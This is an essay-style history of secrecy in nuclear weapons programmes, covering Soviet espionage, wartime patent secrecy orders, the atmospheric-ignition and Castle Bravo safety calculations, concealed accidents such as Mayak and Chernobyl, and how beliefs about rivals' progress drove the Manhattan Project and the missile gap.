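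Employees who talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. According to the official history, secrecy depended less on the threat of punishment than on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), Diana Hollis, who heads the laboratory's classification office, similarly credits the project's success to a "true classification culture".

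Wellerstein is much less impressed by the project's secrecy. He thinks Germany and Japan knew so little mainly because they had hardly any working intelligence operations in the United States, and they missed several prominent leaks. On this view, only one foreign government seriously tried to penetrate the project, and it succeeded. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty.

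The first big Soviet success came in London, where John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had access to secret war files. He sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Because Briggs had not shared his copy in Washington, the Soviets received the British findings at about the same time as American scientists, and possibly a little earlier.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in Britain, joined the British project in May 1941 and passed its secrets to Moscow. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Ord tentatively names Fuchs as the probable source. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946. Ord dates the most valuable delivery, a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb, to October 1945.

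Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviets information about the same design. Neither man knew the other was a spy. Having two independent sources helped convince Soviet officials that the material was not an American trick. One Soviet participant later estimated that spies had supplied about 10,000 typed pages in all.

Fuchs and Hall both worked at the one site where Groves had relaxed his rules, but stricter rules would probably not have kept the bomb's design from Fuchs, who was a theoretical physicist working on it. Other spies succeeded in places where the rules were tighter. George Koval passed on information after getting a job as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, and Cairncross did not work in a laboratory. Compartmentalisation limited what each spy could find out, but Moscow had several spies and could combine their reports.

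### How much of the lead survived

Ord reports that people often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes, whose work Ord draws on, estimates two, mainly because without spies Soviet scientists would not have learned about plutonium until the American government published the Smyth Report in August 1945. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. He also stresses that they could use the stolen information only because their own scientists were so good.

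Gordin is not sure the stolen data saved Soviet scientists any time, because they checked it so laboriously, though he agrees that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, so they probably saved some time. But all these figures are educated guesses, because they depend on how long the work would have taken without the stolen data.

If the estimates of one to three years are right, the American lead would have lasted five to seven years without Soviet spies, instead of four. Espionage would therefore have shortened the lead by roughly a fifth to two-fifths. Even a short delay could have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He agreed in 1950, and some historians argue that he did so partly because he thought his new bomb would discourage the Americans from intervening.

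Ord also compares how long five countries took to develop three weapons, using a table adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Some of these dates depend on what is counted. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used fusion but got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union first tested a true fusion bomb in 1955. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The United States also comes first in the missile dates, although the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the Americans managed a full-range flight.

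By the dates in the table, the United States was at most four years ahead of the Soviet Union in each of the three weapons. The table does not show how much of that lead was due to secrecy, because countries began at different times and made very different efforts. China, for instance, decided to build a bomb only in 1955, when more than half of its 19-year lag had already passed. The table also leaves out Germany and Japan, which tried and failed.

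Britain sent nineteen people to Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and its scientists came home knowing a great deal about the bomb. Yet Britain first tested one three years after the Soviet Union did. The British project took about five years, while the Soviet project took four from Stalin's decision to expand it. Once a country had the basic knowledge, the size of its effort seems to have mattered at least as much as any remaining secrets.

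### What secrecy cost other inventors

Much better data exist on a less famous wartime programme, the US Patent Office's secrecy orders. In July 1940 Congress allowed the office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret and to suspend their patent applications for as long as necessary. Inventors had no right of appeal. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, including applications for radar and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

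The economist Daniel Gross (*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, 2022) identified 8,475 of the secret patent applications in government archives, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. His comparison group was 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret long after 1945.

Officials tended to pick important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the programme's sudden end, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy became shorter.

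Secrecy reduced follow-on invention from the patents of firms that had no government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered but not restricted, or among those of government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original invention. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not forget the originals for good.

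Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field were all put under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none restricted, after allowing for their pre-war records. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut or redirected their research. Large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting was less affected. He leaves open whether the country as a whole invented less, because the most heavily restricted fields grew quickly both before and after the war.

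The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and tracked how often they appeared in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common than the others only in 1945. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but the method could not have detected espionage such as Fuchs's reports to Moscow.

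## How programmes judged and hid their own hazards

The people running a secret programme have to judge its dangers without most of the critics who would check ordinary science. The biggest danger anyone raised during the Manhattan Project was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb, and the fallout harmed people on nearby islands.

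### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to check whether a fission bomb was feasible. They soon decided that it was, and Edward Teller turned the discussion to using one to set off a fusion bomb. Teller noticed that either bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough energy to make the nitrogen around them fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in water vapour and the oceans might also fuse.

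Robert Serber, who was at the meeting, recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that Hans Bethe, later head of Los Alamos's theoretical division, did the calculations and showed that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Serber says it was a question "only for a few hours". *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) presents the matter as less settled. In this account, Bethe estimated that the probability was very low, and Oppenheimer took a train east to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. At Compton's holiday home in Michigan, the two men concluded that they needed experiments to be sure.

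The calculation compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. Hot electrons would give off X-rays, which would escape because air is transparent to them. If the air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it, the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the highest rate that theory allowed. Even at a temperature a hundred times higher than they thought a fusion bomb needed to ignite, they found that the losses would be 60 times too large for the reaction to spread.

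The fullest surviving version of the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere is LA-602, a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic test, so it may not exactly match the reasoning that reassured people before the test. It concluded that energy losses would always exceed gains, though at extreme temperatures only by a factor of about 1.6. A bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to reach those temperatures, and at that size another effect would drain the energy away.

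The three physicists were less confident in their closing paragraphs. They wrote that some more complicated kind of burning might still be possible, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and contamination. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

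In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the nitrogen reactions. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the margin of safety was larger than they had thought. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told the experimenters what the measurements were for. Oppenheimer and Compton had agreed about ten years earlier that experiments were needed, and the United States had exploded many bombs in the meantime.

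### Who was told

Serber complains that Oppenheimer mentioned the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere to Compton on the telephone, and that Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it". It got into a document that went to Washington, where someone would occasionally notice it and ask about it again. So a few officials outside the laboratories knew, but they could hardly have checked the physics. Ord points out that because of wartime secrecy the calculations had no external review, which is less than an ordinary academic paper gets. The scientists also had a reason to want a reassuring answer, since they believed their country needed the bomb.

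By the time of the Trinity test, the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had become a joke. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But when the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere really had caught fire.

German physicists similarly worried that a fission reaction might not stop. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, would not give him a final answer on whether it would. If either fear had been justified, a test by one side would have killed people on both. But neither could have warned the other without revealing that it was working on a bomb.

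In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how Compton approved the experiment, knowing that a runaway reaction in the middle of a city would be a disaster, and chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. He reasoned that Hutchins, a legal scholar, was the wrong person to decide a question about nuclear physics. Physicists were the right people to judge whether the reactor was likely to run out of control, but whether Chicago should bear the risk was not a physics question, and Hutchins was better placed than Compton to speak for the people on campus.

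### Three in a million

In 1959, after talking to Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly* that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation showed it was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Popular accounts often give three in a million as the scientists' estimate, but Buck reported it as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project.

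Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure for the probability of ignition. LA-602 contains no probability, nor anything from which one could be derived. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and had nothing to do with probabilities.

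Buck might have misunderstood Compton. But the article made Compton look willing to gamble with everyone's lives, and Kent knows of no attempt by him to correct it, so Kent infers that Buck probably reported him correctly. If so, Compton's limit was high. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million equals about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Kent estimates that an experiment consistent with the usual rules for radiation hazards could have at most about a one in a million billion chance per year of destroying the world.

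### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons (equal to 5 million tons of TNT). The bomb produced 15 megatons, more than 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest explosion the United States has ever set off. Ord explains that the scientists had assumed one ingredient of the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the ingredient they were relying on.

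The wind was a problem as well as the yield. Hours before the test, forecasters reported that some of the winds were blowing towards inhabited atolls to the east, but the commanders went ahead. Radioactive ash fell on 82 people from Rongelap, more than 150 on Utirik and 28 American servicemen. The Americans evacuated the servicemen first, the people on Rongelap after about two days and those on Utirik after about three. Many of the Rongelap islanders suffered burns and lost their hair, and many who had been children at the time later developed thyroid tumours. The Rongelap islanders went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared that the atoll was still contaminated.

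The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, announced on 11 March that some people had been exposed but that "there were no burns" and all were well. The islanders' burns appeared within days of this statement. At the end of the month the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the boat must have been well inside the danger zone.

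The accident made it much harder to hide the tests from the public. *Experiment in Annihilation* cites newspaper columnists who reported on 7 April that the designers had expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen, which was very close to the truth.

### How much to trust a safety calculation

A calculation can show that a disaster is impossible and still be wrong. The risk that remains has two parts, which Ord and colleagues have tried to separate:

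total risk = (chance that the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance that it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose that an argument, if sound, means there is no risk. If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a flawed one leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the risk the argument calculates. This risk comes from people's ignorance, so it is compatible with Bethe's view that the physics ruled ignition out.

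Ord uses Castle Bravo to suggest that major errors in such calculations are not very rare. He argues that with the whole world at stake, the chance of a major error should have been below 1 per cent. Yet the same laboratory later made one at Castle Bravo, in a somewhat similar calculation, after more work and with better knowledge of fusion. He is therefore unsure that the scientists managed the earlier risk successfully, even though they got the right answer.

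The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists who did the ignition calculation. The Bravo prediction was a best guess, while they deliberately assumed the worst at each step, and their margin of 60 was large enough to cover an error by a factor of three. But the Bravo scientists' mistake was to leave out a reaction that mattered, and a safety margin calculated for one reaction gives little protection against another that nobody has considered. LA-602 itself admitted that the air might burn in some other way. The physicists had good reasons for their conclusion, but they should have checked it more thoroughly before Trinity.

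The bomb project could have had its safety analysis challenged without telling outsiders. Ord suggests a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a second group to analyse the problem independently. Bethe did some of this informally at Berkeley, and Serber describes him demolishing Teller's ideas overnight. But everyone involved had joined to help build the bomb.

Open review also has its limits. In 1999 physicists examined whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York, could create a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. They gave several upper limits for the risk and wrote that even one of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent objected, which he could do because their report was public. But the government had partly relied on the original version when it approved the experiment,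 and as far as Kent knows, the laboratory never asked for approval again.

### Mayak, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. Most of the radioactivity fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted away and settled on a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. Around 270,000 people lived in the area.

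Officials moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within two weeks. They eventually moved about 10,000, but many of these people ate contaminated food for eight months or more before they left. Officials did not tell them why they had to leave. A local newspaper explained a strange glow in the sky as the northern lights.

The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then reconstructed much of what had happened from Soviet scientific papers on radioactivity in lakes, plants and animals. The US Central Intelligence Agency had known about an accident for years, but released its files only in 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

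Some of this secrecy had a military reason in 1957, because details of the secret plant's waste could have helped the Americans estimate how much plutonium it made. But officials could have told villagers not to drink the milk without mentioning plutonium. The military reason also weakened over time, since American spy planes were flying over the region by 1959. For most of the next thirty years, the secrecy mainly kept Soviet citizens from learning what had happened to them.

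### The American radiation experiments

President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994, after newspapers reported that government doctors had injected people with plutonium. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors had injected 18 hospital patients, none of whom could expect any medical benefit. The committee's October 1995 report found evidence that at most one of them had consented.

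The doctors did have a safety problem to solve, because workers on the bomb were absorbing plutonium. The doctors could measure it in the workers' urine but did not know how much was left in the body. During the war they could not easily have explained this to a patient, because the existence of plutonium was secret. But the government revealed it in the Smyth Report in August 1945, and 15 of the 18 injections took place after that.

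A memorandum written for the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947 gives a different reason for secrecy. It ordered officials to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The committee treated this kind of secrecy as a wrong in itself. It recommended that people receive apologies and compensation if officials had hidden information from them to avoid embarrassment or legal liability.

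The committee found records of about 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to have harmed anyone. The committee also examined deliberate releases of radioactivity. In December 1949, for example, the plutonium plant at Hanford released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plants. Announcing the test beforehand might have revealed how the Americans planned to spy on Soviet production, but that hardly explains why people living downwind did not find out until 1986.

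### The RBMK reactor

Soviet engineers developed the RBMK, a reactor for generating electricity, from earlier reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Its emergency shutdown system had a dangerous flaw. The system lowered control rods into the reactor to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, but each rod had a graphite section attached below it. If most of the rods were fully withdrawn, lowering them first replaced water at the bottom of the reactor with graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the power could rise before it fell.

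Engineers measured the effect in 1983 while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, the designers wrote to the other plants about it and said they would make changes. They did not, and the operating instructions did not include the restrictions they recommended. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

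On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had withdrawn almost all the control rods during a test when a violent power surge destroyed the reactor, seconds after they pressed the shutdown button. INSAG-7, a later report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, concludes that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. The operators had a rule about keeping a minimum number of rods in the reactor, but nobody had properly explained to them that breaking it could make the shutdown system dangerous. The group's first report, in 1986, relied on the Soviet government's account and put most of the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 still criticised their actions, but put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the way Soviet institutions handled safety.

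People who estimate reactor risks often miss failures that nobody has foreseen. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites work by Downer and Ramana on this problem. Some reactor designs are claimed to fail only once per million years of operation. At that rate, the chance of even one such failure in the world's roughly 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1.5 per cent, yet there have been several serious accidents. Chernobyl was different because Soviet engineers had measured the flaw three years before the accident. Letters about it had gone to other plants, which suggests that neglect did as much harm as concealment.

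### The case for withholding

Officials had some good reasons for keeping hazards secret. After Castle Bravo, Japanese doctors wanted to know what was in the ash that had fallen on the fishermen. American officials refused to tell them, because its composition would help a rival work out how the bomb was built. They were right about this, since Japanese chemists analysed the ash themselves and physicists in other countries used the results to work out the general type of bomb. In 1942, the Americans could not have asked outside physicists whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere without revealing that they were planning to build one.

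Secrecy can protect a weapon by keeping a rival from learning something it could use. It can also protect an institution from lawsuits, blame or the loss of public support. Officials sometimes defended this second kind of secrecy as a military necessity, arguing that an angry public might shut down a programme the country needed. That argument is much weaker, because it would justify hiding almost any failure, and the secrecy prevents the public from deciding whether the programme is worth its risks.

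The two kinds are easy to confuse because officials can stamp both with the same classification. One test is whether officials could have given a useful warning without revealing the secret. They could have at Rongelap and Mayak, and nothing about the RBMK's control rods would have helped an enemy build a weapon. Even at Oak Ridge, where it was harder to warn people without revealing the secret, the Army eventually let Feynman do so.

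Another test for withholding information is whether the rival already knows it. The Soviet government was still blaming bad meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk long after American intelligence had begun to suspect a military laboratory. Even when withholding is justified at first, someone has to decide when to stop, and in these programmes that was usually the organisation that had caused the harm. Rules that require nuclear plants or AI companies to report incidents to outside bodies take some of that decision away from the organisation.

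## Believing that a rival is ahead

People who accepted the dangers of a secret weapons programme usually did so because they feared the greater danger of an enemy getting the weapon first. Otto Frisch gave this reason when people asked why he had not abandoned the idea of a bomb in 1940 without telling anyone. He answered that Britain was at war and "the idea was reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord, who quotes this answer, describes beating Germany to the bomb as a main aim of many physicists in the British and American projects.

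The reasoning is that a bomb is possible, so a hostile state will build one. If that state alone has the bomb, it can destroy or blackmail everyone else. The only protection is to get the bomb first, so even people who dread the weapon should help make it.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the rival is really building. Suppose an enemy with the only bomb would do 100 units of harm to a country, but only 20 if that country had a bomb too. Building one costs the country 10 units, counting both the money and the danger of bringing such a weapon into the world. If p is the probability that the enemy is building a bomb, the expected harm is:

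- without building, 100p
- with building, 10 + 20p

Building is the better choice if p is above 12.5 per cent. At 50 per cent, the expected harm is 20 units with building and 50 without. At 5 per cent, it is 11 with building and 5 without, so the country should hold back. Suppose instead that building itself causes 40 units of harm, perhaps because the new weapon is likely to start a race with a third country. Building is then the better choice only if p is above 50 per cent. Two people who agree about what the enemy is doing can therefore still disagree about whether to build.

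### Einstein's letter

Albert Einstein signed the most famous warning about a German bomb, a letter to Roosevelt, on 2 August 1939. Szilard had prepared it with help from Wigner and Teller. Einstein told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type were conceivable, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of uranium, help pay for experiments and appoint someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists.

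Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up the slow-moving Uranium Committee. Ord credits the letter with a limited political commitment and some resources for immediate experiments. The full American effort began only after Oliphant brought news of the MAUD report two years later. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, which overstates both what it asked for and what it achieved. Einstein nevertheless regretted signing it. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to develop a bomb, "I would have done nothing."

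The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, but they underestimated its cost, which probably made a German bomb look closer than it was. The MAUD report estimated that a plant that could produce ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much.

### The German decision of 1942

In the spring of 1942 the German physicists were not obviously behind the Americans. That April they got more neutrons out of an experimental reactor than they had put in, three months before the Americans did. Heisenberg later thought they could have asked for a much larger programme at that point, but they did not.

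By then the German army had already lost interest. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, researchers were ordered to stop any work that would not produce results in time for use in the war. Army Ordnance reviewed its uranium project in February 1942 and handed it back to the Reich Research Council. In June, Speer heard from the physicists that a bomb would take three or four years. That was too late to affect the war, and other armaments needed the workers and raw materials. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket cost about 2 billion marks, while the entire wartime nuclear programme cost around 10 million, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

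Historians still disagree about how hard German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker thinks they made as much progress as they could with the materials and resources they had. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme that could fail. The army's report for the February review drew on 140 secret papers. Its introduction and conclusion praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters contained no work on how a bomb would explode. Nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound basis for deciding whether to spend heavily. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

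It is harder to say whether Germany could have built a bomb. Ord thinks it had enough industry, because it spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But according to the figures in Popp and colleagues, the V-2 cost less. It cost about 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project about 2 billion dollars, when a dollar was worth 2.5 marks. The burden on the smaller German economy was similar, though. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a major project had begun by about the middle of 1940. The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable at the start of the war.

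### What the Allies knew

American fears peaked in the same month that Speer chose the rocket. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton was assuming, without any intelligence reports, that German physicists were as clever as his own and might have started earlier. He already wanted faster work on the American bomb, and the warning supported that.

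German physics journals offered better evidence. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in them during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed, including Heisenberg and Hahn. Peierls followed these journals in Britain for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. The continued publication reassured him, whereas Flerov had become suspicious when American physicists stopped publishing.

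The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. In March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a newly published German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that they might be faking their ignorance.

British intelligence also had an informant in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to treat this as final while any definite possibility remained. In the example above, even a 15 per cent chance would justify building if the cost were 10 units, so Groves's caution was not absurd. But intelligence could hardly meet his standard, since failing to find a secret project does not prove that there isn't one.

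Groves's Alsos mission followed the Allied armies across Europe, seizing papers, questioning scientists and testing river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after Alsos had captured the remaining scientists and materials. By then Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left Los Alamos.

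American officials were considering other uses for the bomb well before Alsos reported. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The committee preferred Japan to Germany partly because the Japanese were less likely to learn anything from a bomb that failed to explode, so the fear of German physicists also became a reason to use the bomb against another country.

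On 27 March 1945 Groves discussed the project with the Under Secretary of War. According to Groves's note, they agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but that the project would still need to go ahead. Groves also said that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Byers finds it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. Feynman later said with regret that, while rushing to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

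Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, so the American bomb neither deterred Hitler nor helped defeat him. The Allies protected themselves from a German bomb mostly by winning the war. The sabotage of the heavy-water plant in Norway also helped, as did the Nazis' decision to drive many of their best physicists abroad. Having the bomb first was therefore not the only possible protection, although nobody in 1940 could have counted on the others.

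### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s American officials twice believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in the ability to deliver nuclear weapons. The first scare was over bombers. According to Belfield, American intelligence estimated between 1954 and 1957 that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

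The second scare was over intercontinental missiles, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. On 7 November a panel of outside experts delivered the secret Gaither Report to President Dwight Eisenhower. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

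Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, read secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect a pension.

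As late as 1960, a *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's records described three possible Soviet missile programmes, two of which would have threatened the American bomber bases by the beginning of 1961. Each part of the intelligence community had its own forecast. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, expected the most Soviet missiles. The forecasts fell sharply as photographs arrived from the first American spy satellites.

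| Estimate | Soviet missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

In a memorandum of 6 September 1961, now in the State Department's records, officials admitted that the June figure was probably too high. Two weeks later they issued the new estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. It gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers and included the possibility that the Soviets could fire only a token salvo from a few of them. The common description of the estimate as finding exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones, comes from Ellsberg's later account, which Belfield follows. On any of these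 figures, the United States was probably ahead.

Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev was perhaps not bent on world conquest, since he had passed up his only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. The intelligence analysts thought the Soviets had held back because their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and they were waiting for a better one. The analysts still expected Soviet leaders to want several hundred missiles within a few years. They also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so the Soviet threat was real even though it was not mainly aimed at American cities.

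The analysts' explanation has held up fairly well. They predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate in the State Department's records put the number at 105 to 120 that October. But during the 1960s American analysts underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. Some of the later Soviet build-up may have been a response to the American one, which would make the missile gap a good example of the security dilemma.

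The United States kept building missiles after it discovered that there was no gap, going from about 40 in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let the Soviets know Washington knew they had been bluffing. Nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, although Belfield suggests that it was a response to the humiliation of the speech.

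### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield concludes that the atomic bomb project and the missile build-up both rested on a mistake, and that they mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. On this view, the United States might have brought forward the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. If the bomb had arrived only in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have been more likely. These are guesses, as Belfield partly acknowledges, and the decade seems the shakier of the two because it assumes that no other country would have made a serious effort in the late 1940s.

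Ord judges the physicists by what they could have known and thinks racing Germany was reasonable. They were right to worry most about Hitler having the only bomb, and building one themselves reduced that danger. Ord admits that, predictably, signs of American work also slightly sped up the German project. Belfield concedes much of this, saying in the essay that the scientists were arguably right to join on the information they had, and in the discussion below it that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible.

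The stronger criticism is that the Manhattan Project continued after better information arrived. By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was very small, and after Germany's surrender it was zero, so the race argument no longer gave a reason to build one. Groves and his superiors had other reasons to continue, but those needed a separate defence, and because of secrecy few people were in a position to ask for one. Secrecy had a similar effect during the missile gap. Belfield points out that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's lower estimates and classified the corrected estimate of 1961 above Top Secret.

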